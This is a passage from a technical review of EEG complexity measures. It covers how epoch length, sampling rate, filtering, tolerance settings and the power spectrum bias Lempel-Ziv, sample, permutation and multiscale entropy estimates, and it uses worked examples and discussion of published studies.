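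The main alternative is to divide by the LZ of a shuffled copy. Because the copy is as long as the original, random strings score about 1 on average at any length. The results in *Dynamical Complexity of Short and Noisy Time Series* imply that 16-symbol strings average 5.6 words. If shuffled copies of 0001101001000101 have about that many, this method lowers its score from 1.5 to about 1.1.

However, shuffling corrects only for the bias of a random string, which differs from that of a regular string. The alternating string still has three words at any length. Dividing that count by the count for shuffled copies gives about 0.5 at 16 symbols and 0.01 at 2,500, so the score depends on length almost as much as it did before the correction.

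A single shuffled copy also adds random error. *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity*, a study in rats, therefore divides by the average of 50 shuffled copies.

*Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* divides Lempel-Ziv complexity by nH/log₂ n instead of using shuffled copies, where H is the single-symbol entropy. This corrects for an unequal share of 0s and 1s, and in long strings it should give the same result as shuffling. In short strings it keeps the bias that comes from dividing by n/log₂ n. For most EEG work, averaging over many shuffled copies seems the better choice, although the result is still not free of length effects.

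The score also depends on the parsing algorithm. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* used the 1978 Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which would give the 16-symbol string a score of 1.75 instead of 1.5 with the divisor n/log₂ n. That study divided its scores by those of shuffled copies parsed the same way, which removes much of the difference between algorithms.

### Comparing epochs of different lengths

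The safest comparison between two states uses the same number of samples per epoch, sampling rate, algorithm and divisor. The biases are then similar but not identical, because a more regular signal has a larger bias. A typical random string scores about 70 times as high as the alternating string at 2,500 symbols, but less than twice as high at 16 symbols. Short epochs can therefore understate the difference between a regular state and an irregular one.

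This may be why one volunteer in the propofol study showed a significant difference only with longer epochs, although noisier estimates could also explain it. Epoch length otherwise made little difference in that study. Readers can therefore reasonably compare the direction of an effect across papers with different epoch lengths, as long as each paper used the same length for all the states it compared. They shouldn't compare the values themselves, or apply a cut-off from two-second epochs to ten-second ones.

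Unequal epoch lengths within a study are a more serious problem. Suppose restless patients have only three-second stretches of clean EEG, while calm patients have ten-second stretches. The restless patients would probably score higher even if their brain activity were equally predictable. Cutting every stretch to three seconds avoids this but discards data.

Joining short stretches together is a poorer solution. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues note that a joined string never has more words than its parts have in total and may have far fewer. For example, 01010101 has three words, and two copies joined together still have only three. Data joined from many pieces would also have artificial jumps at the joins, which could create patterns that never occurred in the brain.

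The number of epochs also matters because LZ varies a lot while people are awake. Patel (2019), in *Using long-wear electroencephalography to ascertain the variability of Lempel-Ziv Complexity (LZc) measures*, recorded one person for eight days and another for four, and computed LZ for every ten-second segment. LZ was higher on average in waking than in any stage of sleep. But averages over waking samples of 1 to 120 minutes varied widely, though less for longer samples, and a person's LZ could differ significantly from one day to the next.

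Patel concludes that LZ may not indicate the level of consciousness. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from data on two people going about their daily lives, where movement and equipment add noise. The result is still a good reason not to treat a few minutes of waking EEG as someone's fixed baseline.

### Sampling rate changes the entropy rate

Even an infinitely long recording would give different scores at different sampling rates. The string that switches symbol with a fixed probability q shows why. Montoya and colleagues relate q to r, the correlation between neighbouring samples, also called the lag-1 autocorrelation:

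q = (1 − r)/2.

With r = 0.9, the string switches symbol in 5 per cent of steps, and the earlier formula for such strings gives an entropy rate of 0.29 bits per sample.

Suppose an analyst keeps only every second sample. Two neighbours in the new string differ if exactly one of the two original steps between them was a switch, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. This corresponds to r = 0.81, the square of 0.9. Keeping every fourth sample gives r = 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and an entropy rate of 0.66 bits per sample. The results for a string that starts with 1,000 samples a second are as follows.

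| Samples kept | Samples per second | r | Bits per sample | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 286 |
| every 2nd | 500 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 226 |
| every 4th | 250 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 166 |
| every 8th | 125 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 108 |

The score more than doubles from the first row to the third, although the analyst has only discarded data. Information per second falls, because dropping samples can't add information. Normalised LZ is a score per symbol, so it follows the fourth column.

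Rapp, Cellucci and colleagues (2001), in *Effective normalization of complexity measurements for epoch length and sampling frequency*, noted that algorithmic complexity depends on both length and sampling rate. They proposed a measure of algorithmic redundancy, based on Shannon's definition, and reported that it depends on neither for stationary systems. Shannon's redundancy is the fraction by which entropy falls short of its maximum. In the example above, this is 1 minus the entropy rate, which falls from 0.71 to 0.34 when one keeps only every fourth sample. This simple redundancy depends on the sampling rate, so their result must rely on a more specific definition or on the systems they examined.

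### How a ranking can reverse

Changing the sampling rate can reverse the order of the states' scores, which does more harm than raising them all in proportion. Suppose state A produces a string by tossing a coin and writing down each result twice, so that the tosses 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 become 1100111100. Every second symbol is fully predictable, so the entropy rate is 0.5 bits per sample. State B produces the switching string with r = 0.6, which has a higher entropy rate of 0.72 bits per sample.

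Keeping every second sample of A leaves the original coin tosses, with 1.0 bit per sample. The same step reduces r in B to 0.36, which gives 0.90 bits per sample. A now has the higher score, although neither state has changed.

The ranking of A and B still reverses when the scores are converted to bits per second. At 200 samples a second, A produces 100 bits a second and B produces 144. At 100 samples a second, A still produces 100, but B produces only 90. The samples discarded from A held no extra information because the dependence between its samples ends after two samples, whereas in B the dependence fades gradually and every sample adds some information.

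A drug or a change of sleep stage could alter how quickly dependence fades in a real recording. A large effect, such as that of deep anaesthesia, is less likely to reverse than a small one. Still, a difference that appears at only one sampling rate is weak evidence that one state is more varied than another.

### The filter before downsampling

Dropping samples works in the examples above because they begin with binary strings, but with voltages it can create slow waves that were not in the signal. A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. At 100 samples a second, a 90 Hz wave completes nine-tenths of a cycle between samples, so its sampled values match those of a 10 Hz wave running in the opposite direction. This error is called aliasing, and later processing can't remove it because the false 10 Hz wave is indistinguishable from a real one.

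The remedy is to apply a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above a cut-off, before dropping any samples. Most resampling functions do this automatically, but code that only keeps every tenth sample does not. Practical filters don't cut off perfectly sharply, so the cut-off should be somewhat below half of the new sampling rate.

Low-pass filtering lowers LZ, and dropping samples afterwards raises it. White noise sampled 1,000 times a second has an entropy rate of 1 bit per sample after binarization at the median. An ideal low-pass filter at 100 Hz makes neighbouring samples more alike. If the noise is Gaussian, the filtered signal crosses its median only about 115 times a second, which limits the entropy rate to about 0.5 bits per sample. Keeping every fifth sample leaves 200 samples a second, exactly twice the cut-off frequency. These samples are independent again, so the entropy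 rate returns to 1 bit per sample.

The Lempel-Ziv score depends heavily on the ratio of the sampling rate to the filter cut-off. Two laboratories that both filter at 40 Hz but sample at 250 Hz and 1,000 Hz will get different scores from identical brain activity. To compare their scores, both recordings should be brought to the same sampling rate with the same filter before they are binarized.

Analysts sometimes choose the sampling rate for reasons unrelated to the brain. *Multidimensional EEG mechanisms and explainable prediction of responsiveness to posterior parietal HD-tDCS* used 100 samples a second to reduce computation, which excludes frequencies above 50 Hz. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* used 64 samples a second, which excludes those above 32 Hz. Both choices may be sensible for noisy recordings from patients, but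 they remove most of the gamma band, where propofol had a clear effect.

### Tests on the same recordings

*Effects of sampling parameter variation on the complexity analysis of EEG* (2002) comes close to separating the effects of length and sampling rate in real data. It reports the algorithmic complexity and approximate entropy of rat EEG for different numbers of samples, sampling rates and durations. At a fixed sampling rate, longer recordings gave more stable values. A lower sampling rate distinguished the recordings better, both when the duration was fixed and when the number of samples was fixed. The second comparison is more useful because a change in the number of symbols can't explain it. Lower rates may work better because at high rates most symbols repeat the one before, which leaves less room for states to differ.

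That is an argument against always using the highest available rate, but it doesn't show which rate is best for human EEG. With a fixed number of samples, a lower rate also means a longer recording, which captures more slow activity and gives the subject's state more time to change.

Evidence from muscle recordings is similar. *How does downsampling affect needle electromyography signals?* (2026) found that LZ with 100 amplitude levels was among the most useful features for classifying signals after heavy downsampling. A feature that counted peaks at least five samples wide stopped being useful, because downsampling made the peaks too narrow to detect. But LZ can stay useful even if downsampling shifts its values, because a classifier trained separately at each sampling rate can adjust to the shift. The same shift could make a fixed clinical cut-off inaccurate.

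## Sample, permutation and multiscale entropy in short recordings

Sample, permutation and multiscale entropy work on the voltages or their rank order, so they need no binary threshold. The amount of data each measure needs depends on its parameters. A five-second epoch at 250 samples a second contains 1,250 samples, which is plenty for sample entropy at its usual settings but too few for permutation entropy with patterns of six samples. For multiscale entropy, 1,250 samples can also be too few at the coarse scales many papers report.

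### Sample entropy and the supply of matches

To compute sample entropy, the analyst chooses a template length m, usually 2, and a tolerance r, usually a fraction of the signal's standard deviation (SD). Two stretches of signal match if none of their corresponding samples differ by more than the tolerance. In slightly simpler notation than that of Costa, Goldberger and Peng (2005), in *Multiscale entropy analysis of biological signals*, the formula is

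SampEn = −ln(A/B),

where B is the number of pairs of stretches that match for m samples and A is the number that match for m + 1. If every match survives the extra sample, the entropy is 0. If half of them do, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a recording consists of the nine samples 1, 5, 2, 1, 5, 3, 1, 5, 2, and we calculate its sample entropy with m = 2 and a tolerance of 0.5. The sequence 1, 5 occurs three times, which gives three matching pairs. The calculation leaves out the final 5, 2 because no sample follows it, and no other sequences match. The samples that follow 1, 5 are 2, 3 and 2, so only one of the three pairs still matches when the next sample is included, and the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10. Raising the tolerance to 1.5 makes the values 2 and 3 count as equal. Five pairs then match,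 all five still match when the next sample is included, and the entropy is 0.

Dropping the ninth sample makes the first result undefined. The only pair that still matches for two samples does not match at the third, so the calculation would need the logarithm of 0. Approximate entropy, an older measure, avoids this by counting each stretch as a match for itself, but doing so makes short signals look more regular than they are.

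The number of matches in an epoch is roughly proportional to the square of its length. In white noise, with a tolerance of 0.2 SD, about 1,100 pairs of three-sample sequences should match in an epoch of 1,250 samples, but only two or three in an epoch of 62. Going from two such matches to three lowers sample entropy by 0.41, whereas published group differences in EEG range from about 0.02 to 0.20, according to *On the estimation of brain signal entropy from sparse neuroimaging data* (Grandy, Garrett and colleagues, 2016).

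A wider tolerance gives more matches but ignores more of the signal's detail. Costa and colleagues describe 0.1 to 0.2 SD as typical, while many brain studies use 0.5 SD. White noise has a sample entropy of 2.19 at 0.2 SD and 1.29 at 0.5 SD, so results from the two settings are not comparable.

Tying the tolerance to the SD makes the measure independent of amplifier gain but vulnerable to artefacts. If a few large spikes double the SD of an epoch of white noise, a tolerance of 0.2 SD doubles too. The entropy of the ordinary samples then falls from 2.19 to about 1.50, although they are as unpredictable as before.

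Grandy and colleagues simulated 1,000 signals for each of two types of noise, with lengths from 32 to 32,768 samples. Entropy estimates were too high for short signals, and the error was larger for 1/f noise, in which power falls with frequency roughly as it does in EEG. They attribute this difference to the SD, which is too small in a short epoch because the epoch misses the slowest and largest waves. The tolerance is then too strict, and too few stretches match. When they took the SD from the longer signal, the errors were similar for both types of noise.

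Their remedy is to pool matches from separate epochs before taking the logarithm, using only stretches that lie within a single epoch. This avoids the false patterns that joining epochs creates for LZ. In the simulations, even three-sample segments gave accurate results when there were enough segments.

Pooling does not replace missing data, though. The team also compared resting EEG with eyes open and closed in 19 young adults, using 20 segments of about four seconds per condition. Depending on how they divided the data, they detected 77 to 94 per cent of the differences found in the full set when they used half of it, and 37 to 65 per cent when they used a sixteenth. False positives did not become much more common. This suggests that, when both conditions have the same amount of data, a null result from a short recording is weak evidence of no difference. If the amounts differ, the condition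 with less data will tend to score higher, as with LZ.

### Permutation entropy and the supply of patterns

Permutation entropy, which Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe introduced in 2002, is the Shannon entropy of the rank-order patterns in a signal:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of windows that show each pattern. The order d is the number of samples in a window, and the delay is the spacing between them. With order 3 and a delay of 1, the samples 4, 7, 5, 6 give two windows, 4, 7, 5 and 7, 5, 6. In the first, the lowest value comes first and the highest second. In the second, the highest comes first and the lowest second. With a delay of 2, each window would use every second sample.

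The maximum entropy for the d! possible patterns is ln d!, which white noise reaches in an endless recording. In a finite recording, some patterns occur more often than they should by luck and others less often. The observed shares are therefore less even than the true ones, and the entropy comes out too low. A first approximation to this bias is

bias ≈ (number of patterns − 1) / (2 × number of windows).

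For an epoch of 1,250 samples and a delay of 1, this gives the following values.

| Order | Possible patterns | Windows | Maximum entropy (nats) | Approximate downward bias (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1,248 | 1.79 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,247 | 3.18 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 120 | 1,246 | 4.79 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 720 | 1,245 | 6.58 | 0.29 |

At order 6 there are 720 patterns and fewer than two windows per pattern. Even if every pattern were equally likely and the windows were independent, about 130 patterns would never appear, and the true bias would be closer to 0.33 than 0.29. At order 7 there are 5,040 patterns but only 1,244 windows, so the estimate can't exceed ln 1,244, or 7.13 nats, although the theoretical maximum is 8.53.

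The formula is only approximate for real signals because the windows overlap. Two neighbouring windows of order 6 share five samples, so the first pattern leaves only six possibilities for the second.

The bias also differs between states. If a waking EEG uses all 720 patterns of order 6 and an EEG under anaesthesia uses only 100, the formula gives biases of 0.29 and 0.04 nats, so short epochs would shrink the measured difference by about 0.25 nats. Averaging the entropies of many epochs does not reduce this bias. Adding up the pattern counts of 60 such epochs before computing the entropy reduces it to about 0.005 nats at order 6, as long as the subject's state doesn't change between epochs.

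Missing patterns are easy to misinterpret. In the chaotic logistic map with k = 4, three successive values are never in decreasing order, and Zozor and colleagues report that some researchers take such "forbidden patterns" as a sign that a signal is deterministic. They call the idea controversial because some random series have forbidden patterns and some chaotic ones don't. In five seconds of EEG at order 6, many patterns will be missing because the epoch is too short.

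Random error is a separate problem from bias. Ricci and Perinelli (2022) note that most studies of changes in permutation entropy ignore statistical significance, probably because the uncertainty is hard to estimate from a single recording. They propose estimating it from surrogates, which are artificial signals that keep some properties of the recording and randomise the rest.

### Ties

The definition of permutation entropy assumes that no two samples in a window are equal, but amplifiers store voltages in discrete steps, so ties occur. Many programs break a tie by treating the earlier sample as the lower one. In a coin-toss string of 0s and 1s, three out of four windows of order 2 then count as rises, because 00 and 11 are counted along with 01. The string's entropy is 0.56 nats, compared with 0.69 for a random signal without ties. A perfectly flat signal has only rises, so its entropy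 is 0.

Adding a little random noise to break the ties causes the opposite error, because it gives a flat signal the maximum entropy. *Calculating permutation entropy without permutations* (2020) cites an earlier paper on equal values whose title includes the warning that they "can lead to false conclusions". The risk seems greatest for the nearly flat EEG of very deep anaesthesia or severe brain injury, where the brain's signal may span only a few amplifier steps. The rule for ties could determine whether entropy appears to rise or fall there.

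Berger (2021), in *On the Efficiency and Interpretability of Permutation Entropy in Quantitative Electroencephalography*, discarded every epoch with tied values. This is the cleanest solution if ties are rare, but if they occur mainly in one state, it removes the most typical epochs of that state.

### What order 3 measures

The small bias at order 3 makes it attractive for short epochs, but Berger found that in EEG it amounts to little more than a count of peaks and troughs. He analysed 1.6 million 20-second epochs from a public collection of sleep recordings, resampled to 200 samples a second. Of the six patterns, two are a steady rise or fall, and the other four contain a peak or a trough. Within each group the patterns were about equally common, so the entropy depends almost entirely on q, the share of windows with a peak or trough:

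H ≈ q ln(4/q) + (1 − q) ln(2/(1 − q)).

This function rises until q reaches 2/3, which few EEG epochs exceed. The rank correlation between order-3 permutation entropy and a simple count of zigzags in the signal was 0.99998, and it was 0.999 in another 4.1 million epochs, from children with epilepsy. Berger describes order-3 permutation entropy as a complicated way of counting these zigzags.

The share of peaks and troughs, which *Ordinal Patterns Based Change Points Detection* (2025) calls the turning rate, can still be useful. The paper reports that Bandt used it to identify sleep stages that closely matched those assigned by experts. But the turning rate depends on how fast the signal oscillates, so a fall in order-3 permutation entropy may mean only that the EEG has slowed.

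Permutation entropy also depends on the sampling rate. A clean 10 Hz wave has 20 peaks and troughs a second, so q is 0.08 at 250 samples a second and 0.2 at 100. By the formula above, H rises from 1.03 to 1.33 nats for the same wave. A longer delay has a similar effect, and Berger treats it as a form of downsampling that can cause aliasing unless the analyst filters the signal first.

### Averaging blocks in multiscale entropy

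For multiscale entropy at scale s, the analyst computes sample entropy after replacing each block of s samples by its average:

y(j) = [x((j − 1)s + 1) + ... + x(js)] / s.

Multiscale entropy averages consecutive samples in non-overlapping blocks, so 2, 4, 9, 7, 1, 3 becomes 3, 8, 2 at scale 2 and 5, 3.67 at scale 3. At scale 20, an epoch of 1,250 samples is reduced to 62 values. Costa and colleagues developed the method on heartbeat series of 20,000 beats, which leaves 1,000 values at that scale. Grandy and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 100 and preferably 900 points per scale, and mention brain-imaging papers that used as few as 50.

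Block averaging is also a crude low-pass filter. At 250 samples a second, scale 20 leaves 12.5 averages a second, which can represent only frequencies below 6.25 Hz. A 10 Hz alpha wave should be removed, but it keeps about 23 per cent of its amplitude and appears as a false 2.5 Hz wave. A 6.25 Hz wave, which should pass intact, loses more than a third of its amplitude. Coarse-scale entropy may therefore partly reflect the alpha rhythm in someone with strong alpha activity.

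### A tolerance fixed at scale 1

Averaging shrinks the signal's SD, which creates a further problem if the tolerance stays fixed. Most studies set the tolerance from the smallest scale and reuse it at all the others, according to *Considerations regarding the selection of the parameter r*, a tutorial from the online physiological data archive PhysioNet. Averaging then makes the signal smaller relative to the tolerance, so more stretches match and entropy falls.

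White noise is equally unpredictable at every scale, so it shows the size of this effect. These are the expected results for a 1,250-sample epoch with a tolerance of 0.2 SD, either set once at scale 1 or recalculated at each scale.

| Scale | Samples left | Entropy, fixed | Entropy, recalculated | Three-sample matches, fixed | Three-sample matches, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
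| 4 | 312 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 530 | 70 |
| 10 | 125 | 1.06 | 2.19 | 310 | 11 |
| 20 | 62 | 0.75 | 2.19 | 190 | 2 or 3 |

With a fixed tolerance, entropy falls by two thirds even though the noise becomes no easier to predict. Recalculating the tolerance removes the false decline but leaves almost no matches at scale 20, so the corrected measure needs much more data.

Costa and colleagues chose the fixed tolerance because, they argue, the way variance shrinks under averaging is part of the signal's temporal structure, so the measure should include it. With a fixed tolerance, white noise starts with higher entropy than 1/f noise but falls below it at scales above 4, while 1/f noise stays nearly level. This agrees with their view that white noise has no structure on longer time scales and should not count as complex. Recalculating the tolerance instead gives white noise the highest entropy at every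 scale.

Nikulin and Brismar objected in 2004 that the fixed tolerance mixes changes in variance with changes in regularity. The objection seems right for brain research. It is legitimate to measure variance at different time scales, but a power spectrum does so directly. When variance is reported as entropy, readers may conclude that the order of events in the brain has changed.

Sixteen years later, *Standard multiscale entropy reflects neural dynamics at mismatched temporal scales* (Kosciessa, Kloosterman and Garrett, 2020) reviewed the literature and found that over 90 per cent of neuroscientific applications still used a fixed tolerance. Recent papers don't always make clear whether the tolerance is fixed or recalculated at each scale. *Atypical Age‐Related Patterns of Neural Signal Complexity in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, an EEG study from 2026, uses 20 scales, m = 2 and a tolerance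 of 0.2 times "the standard deviation of the time series", which could mean either.

### Fast activity at slow scales

Kosciessa and colleagues tested how much the fixed tolerance matters. Earlier studies had found that entropy is higher in older adults than in younger ones at fine scales and lower at coarse scales. Researchers had interpreted this as a shift from slow, brain-wide processing to fast, local processing. The team recorded eyes-open resting EEG from 47 younger adults (mean age 26) and 52 older adults (mean age 69). They used m = 2, a tolerance of 0.5 SD and 42 scales, and pooled matches across three-second epochs.

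The standard method reproduced both age differences. Recalculating the tolerance at each scale reduced the effect size of the coarse-scale difference from 0.58 to 0.07 (a correlation, where 0 means no difference).

The older group had more high-frequency power, and averaging removes high frequencies. Suppose a younger and an older person both have signals with a total variance of 4, so a tolerance of 0.5 SD is 1 for both. Slow activity accounts for 3 of the 4 in the younger person and 1 in the older person. After averaging removes the fast activity, the tolerance of 1 is 0.58 SD of the remaining signal for the younger person and a full SD for the older one. If the slow activity is equally random in both, the entropies are about 1.15 and 0.65, and this difference at a slow scale comes from the fast activity that averaging removed.

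At fine scales, where little or no averaging has taken place, recalculating the tolerance barely changed the age effect, which was 0.44 with the fixed tolerance and 0.45 with the recalculated one. The effect fell to 0.09 when the team first removed slow activity with a high-pass filter. Fine scales contain the whole signal, including large slow waves, so entropy at those scales partly describes the balance of slow and fast power. Once the team controlled for how steeply power falls with frequency, fine-scale entropy no longer predicted age group.

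Simulations confirmed the mismatch. With the fixed tolerance, adding a strong 10 Hz rhythm to 1/f noise lowered entropy even at scales too coarse to contain the rhythm. With a recalculated tolerance and a better low-pass filter, the rhythm affected entropy only at scales that contained it.

Some age differences remained under stricter methods. When each scale was restricted to a narrow frequency band, older adults had higher entropy in the alpha band and lower entropy in the beta band (about 12–20 Hz). People with more frequent bursts of a rhythm had lower entropy in that band, as expected of a measure of irregularity. Beta power did not track beta entropy consistently, so entropy added some information beyond power in that band. These findings came from an exploratory comparison of several filters in one sample and need replication.

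Kosciessa and colleagues recommend four changes:

- Recalculate the tolerance at every scale.
- Use high-pass or band-pass filters to check which frequencies produce an effect.
- Control statistically for spectral power, including the part outside the rhythms.
- Compare the result with phase-shuffled surrogates, which keep the power spectrum of the recording but randomise the timing of its waves.

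The first of these costs almost nothing when there is enough data to pool, and there is little reason to omit it.

The same mismatch could affect comparisons between conscious states. If the tolerance is fixed, anything that adds fast activity to the waking EEG, including muscle tension, would lower its coarse-scale entropy. An anaesthetic that suppressed this fast activity could then appear to make slow brain activity more irregular.

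### Higher entropy in alpha coma

In the rare condition alpha coma, a patient's EEG shows a widespread rhythm at 8–12 Hz, the same frequency as the normal waking alpha rhythm. The coma rhythm usually doesn't change when the patient is stimulated. Degano, Misirocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Electrophysiological Signatures of Alpha Coma*, found higher sample entropy in these patients than in healthy people, the opposite of the usual pattern.

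The study included 14 patients at the University Hospitals of Geneva, 12 of them after cardiac arrest and two after a stroke. None had received sedation for at least 24 hours before the recording, and 11 died in hospital. The 14 controls were of similar age and came from an open dataset of healthy people resting with their eyes closed. The team took two minutes of EEG from each person, filtered it to 8–12 Hz, resampled it to 48 Hz and computed sample entropy with m = 2 and r = 0.5. They averaged the results over the five channels with the strongest alpha rhythm in each group.

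Entropy was 1.6 standard deviations higher in the patients. Neither alpha power nor a measure of synchronisation between channels differed significantly, and the entropy difference remained after the team controlled for alpha power. Degano and colleagues suggest that the rhythm comes from a damaged cortex cut off from deeper brain structures, and that its irregularity is a form of noise. They warn clinicians not to take a variable EEG of this kind as a sign of recovery.

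Everyone contributed about 5,760 samples, so recording length can't explain the result, but the equipment might. All the patients were recorded on clinical systems in a hospital, mostly with 19 electrodes, and all the controls on a research amplifier with 64. The team applied the same filters, new reference and 19 electrode positions to both groups, but no later processing can fully separate the effect of coma from that of the amplifier, the electrodes and the room. The channels also came from different parts of the scalp in the two groups.

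Amplifier noise is spread fairly evenly over frequencies, so more of it should make power fall less steeply as frequency rises. Power fell more steeply in the patients than in the controls, which makes a generally noisier recording a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out noise within the alpha band.

The tolerance might also explain the result. Healthy alpha activity often comes in bursts. Strong bursts raise the SD over two minutes, which makes the tolerance large relative to the signal in the quiet stretches between them and lowers entropy. A rhythm with a steadier amplitude would have a higher entropy even if its timing were equally regular. This assumes that the tolerance was the usual 0.5 SD, but the methods section gives it only as 0.5. If it was in raw voltage units, the size of the signal would affect the result directly, although controlling for alpha power should have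 removed part of that effect. Dividing each signal by its amplitude envelope before computing the entropy would test both possibilities.

Even if the difference is real, it conflicts less with earlier work than it seems to. Most studies that found low entropy in unconscious people analysed a broad range of frequencies, where large slow waves lower the estimate. Degano and colleagues removed those waves and acknowledge that focusing on the alpha range makes comparison with other patients difficult. Given the steeper fall in power, the same patients might well have had lower entropy than the controls in the unfiltered signal.

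The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these two sets of recordings differ, but weak evidence that coma can raise entropy. A much more convincing study would compare the patients with healthy volunteers recorded on the Geneva hospital's own equipment, and would report both the broadband and the alpha-band values.

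## Whether complexity adds anything to the power spectrum

A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's power lies at each frequency. In EEG, power falls as frequency rises. Researchers call the steepness of this fall the aperiodic slope, which they measure after setting aside peaks such as the alpha rhythm. The spectrum is easier to compute and interpret than LZ, and some researchers suspect that LZ only measures it in a roundabout way. Their argument has three premises:

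1. If a signal is stationary and Gaussian, its power spectrum fixes both its entropy rate and the statistics of its thresholded string.
2. Short epochs of EEG are close to stationary and Gaussian.
3. Loss of consciousness makes the aperiodic slope steeper.

If these are all true, LZ should fall when someone loses consciousness, even if nothing else about their brain activity changes.

### From spectrum to symbols

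A signal is Gaussian if every weighted sum of its samples follows a bell curve. Its mean and the correlations between its samples then determine all its other statistics. The power spectrum of a stationary signal contains the same information as these correlations, so no statistical test can distinguish two stationary Gaussian signals with the same mean and spectrum.

The Kolmogorov-Szegő formula gives the entropy rate of such a signal:

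h = ½ log₂(2πe) + (1/2F) ∫ log₂ S(f) df, integrated from 0 to F,

where F is half the sampling rate and S(f) is the power at frequency f, scaled so that its average over all frequencies equals the signal's variance. The second term is half the average logarithm of power. Among signals with the same variance, this average is highest for white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. Suppose power is 1.6 in the lower half of the frequency range and 0.4 in the upper half. The entropy rate is then 0.16 bits per sample lower than for white noise with a power of 1 throughout. With a steeper split of 1.9 and 0.1, it is 0.60 bits lower.

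The formula applies to voltages, while LZ works on 0s and 1s. The arcsine law connects the two. If two samples of a Gaussian signal have a correlation of r, and the threshold is the mean, their symbols have a correlation of

c = (2/π) arcsin r.

Neighbouring symbols then differ with probability (1 − c)/2. If neighbouring voltages have r = 0.9, their symbols have c = 0.71, and the string switches in 14 per cent of steps. The law applies only to pairs of samples. The probabilities of longer patterns generally have no formula this simple, but the spectrum still determines them. It also does so if the analyst thresholds the Hilbert amplitude, because the amplitude is computed from the voltages.

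The following values are for Gaussian signals sampled 200 times a second, whose power is constant below 1 Hz and follows a power law from 1 to 100 Hz.

| Power falls as | Variance that the past can't predict | Correlation of neighbouring voltages | Steps that switch symbol | Upper limit on the string's entropy rate (bits per sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fall (white noise) | 100% | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
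| 1/f | 48% | 0.71 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 1/f² | 4% | 0.98 | 6% | 0.34 |

Medel, Irani and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity and 1/f slope jointly reflect brain states*, found the same pattern when they computed LZ itself. They simulated 256 five-second signals with slopes from 0 to 2, gave each frequency a random phase, and binarized each signal at its median. LZ fell steadily as the slope steepened, and a smooth curve fitted the results with an R² above 0.99. Signals built this way are very nearly Gaussian, so a close relation between slope and LZ was to be expected.

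However, even in these simulations, the slope alone did not determine LZ. For a given slope, LZ was higher when the power law began at a higher frequency, and lower when the team removed the highest frequencies. The premise is about the whole spectrum, which the slope reduces to one number.

An even simpler summary is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbouring samples. Montoya and colleagues found that it tracked LZ closely in EEG, both across the trials described earlier and in one person's resting recording, where LZ was higher and autocorrelation lower with eyes open than with eyes closed. They conclude that LZ may not capture more than standard correlation methods do in typical EEG recordings.

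These recordings are a poor test of that conclusion, because the team had filtered them to 8–13 Hz. At the 2,000 samples a second used for the trials, an ideally filtered signal in this band must have a lag-1 autocorrelation between 0.9992 and 0.9997, and where it falls in that range depends mostly on the speed of the alpha rhythm. LZ also depends on that speed, because it rises with the number of times the wave crosses its threshold, so the two measures are almost certain to be correlated. The windows were also very short. The one before the stimulus lasted 100 milliseconds, about one alpha cycle.

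Montoya and colleagues themselves deny that LZ and autocorrelation are mathematically equivalent. A 10 Hz sine wave sampled 250 times a second has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.97 and switches symbol in 8 per cent of steps. Gaussian noise with the same lag-1 autocorrelation switches equally often. The sine wave's string has an entropy rate of 0 because it switches at regular intervals. The noise's string has a much higher entropy rate. A full spectrum would also distinguish the two signals, since the sine wave has a single sharp peak.

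### How close EEG is to a Gaussian signal

Real EEG is not exactly Gaussian. Alpha waves come in bursts, and very deep anaesthesia can cause burst suppression, in which the EEG alternates between near silence and sudden activity. The second premise can still be good enough if such features have little effect on LZ. Medel and colleagues simulated one kind of departure from Gaussian signals by starting all the waves at increasingly similar points in their cycles. LZ hardly changed until the starting points were almost identical.

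The usual test for real recordings is to compare them with phase-randomised surrogates. A Fourier transform describes an epoch as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is its position in its cycle at the start of the epoch. To make a surrogate, the analyst keeps the amplitudes, replaces the phases with random ones and adds the waves back together. The surrogate has the same spectrum as the recording but is otherwise close to Gaussian noise.

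The four samples 1, 0, 0, 0 show how much this can change. Advancing their slowest wave by a quarter of a cycle gives 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The mean is still 0.25 and the squares still add up to 1. With each series joined into a loop, the products of neighbouring samples add up to 0 in both. The power spectrum is therefore the same, but the single spike is gone.

The analyst then divides the LZ of the recording by the average LZ of many surrogates. A ratio of 1 means that the recording is as irregular as expected from its spectrum. If two states differ in ordinary LZ but have the same ratio, the spectrum accounts for the difference.

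Maschke, Belloli and colleagues (2024), in *The role of etiology in the identification of clinical markers of consciousness*, applied this test to resting EEG from 260 patients at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. Most had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome or were in a minimally conscious state. They filtered the recordings to 1–45 Hz, binarized ten-second epochs at the mean and computed single-channel LZ. They normalised LZ in two ways, by 100 shuffled copies of the binary string and by 100 phase-randomised surrogates of the voltage.

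Across patients, shuffle-normalised LZ had a correlation of 0.93 with the aperiodic slope, and was higher when the slope was flatter. For phase-normalised LZ, which divides by the surrogates instead, the correlation was 0.52. Among 84 patients with traumatic brain injury or stroke, shuffle-normalised LZ had a correlation of 0.34 with the diagnosed level of consciousness and 0.39 with the score on a bedside test of behaviour. Phase-normalised LZ had no significant relation to diagnosis after correction for multiple tests. Maschke and colleagues conclude that LZ's relation to diagnosis comes largely, but not exclusively, from spectral changes.

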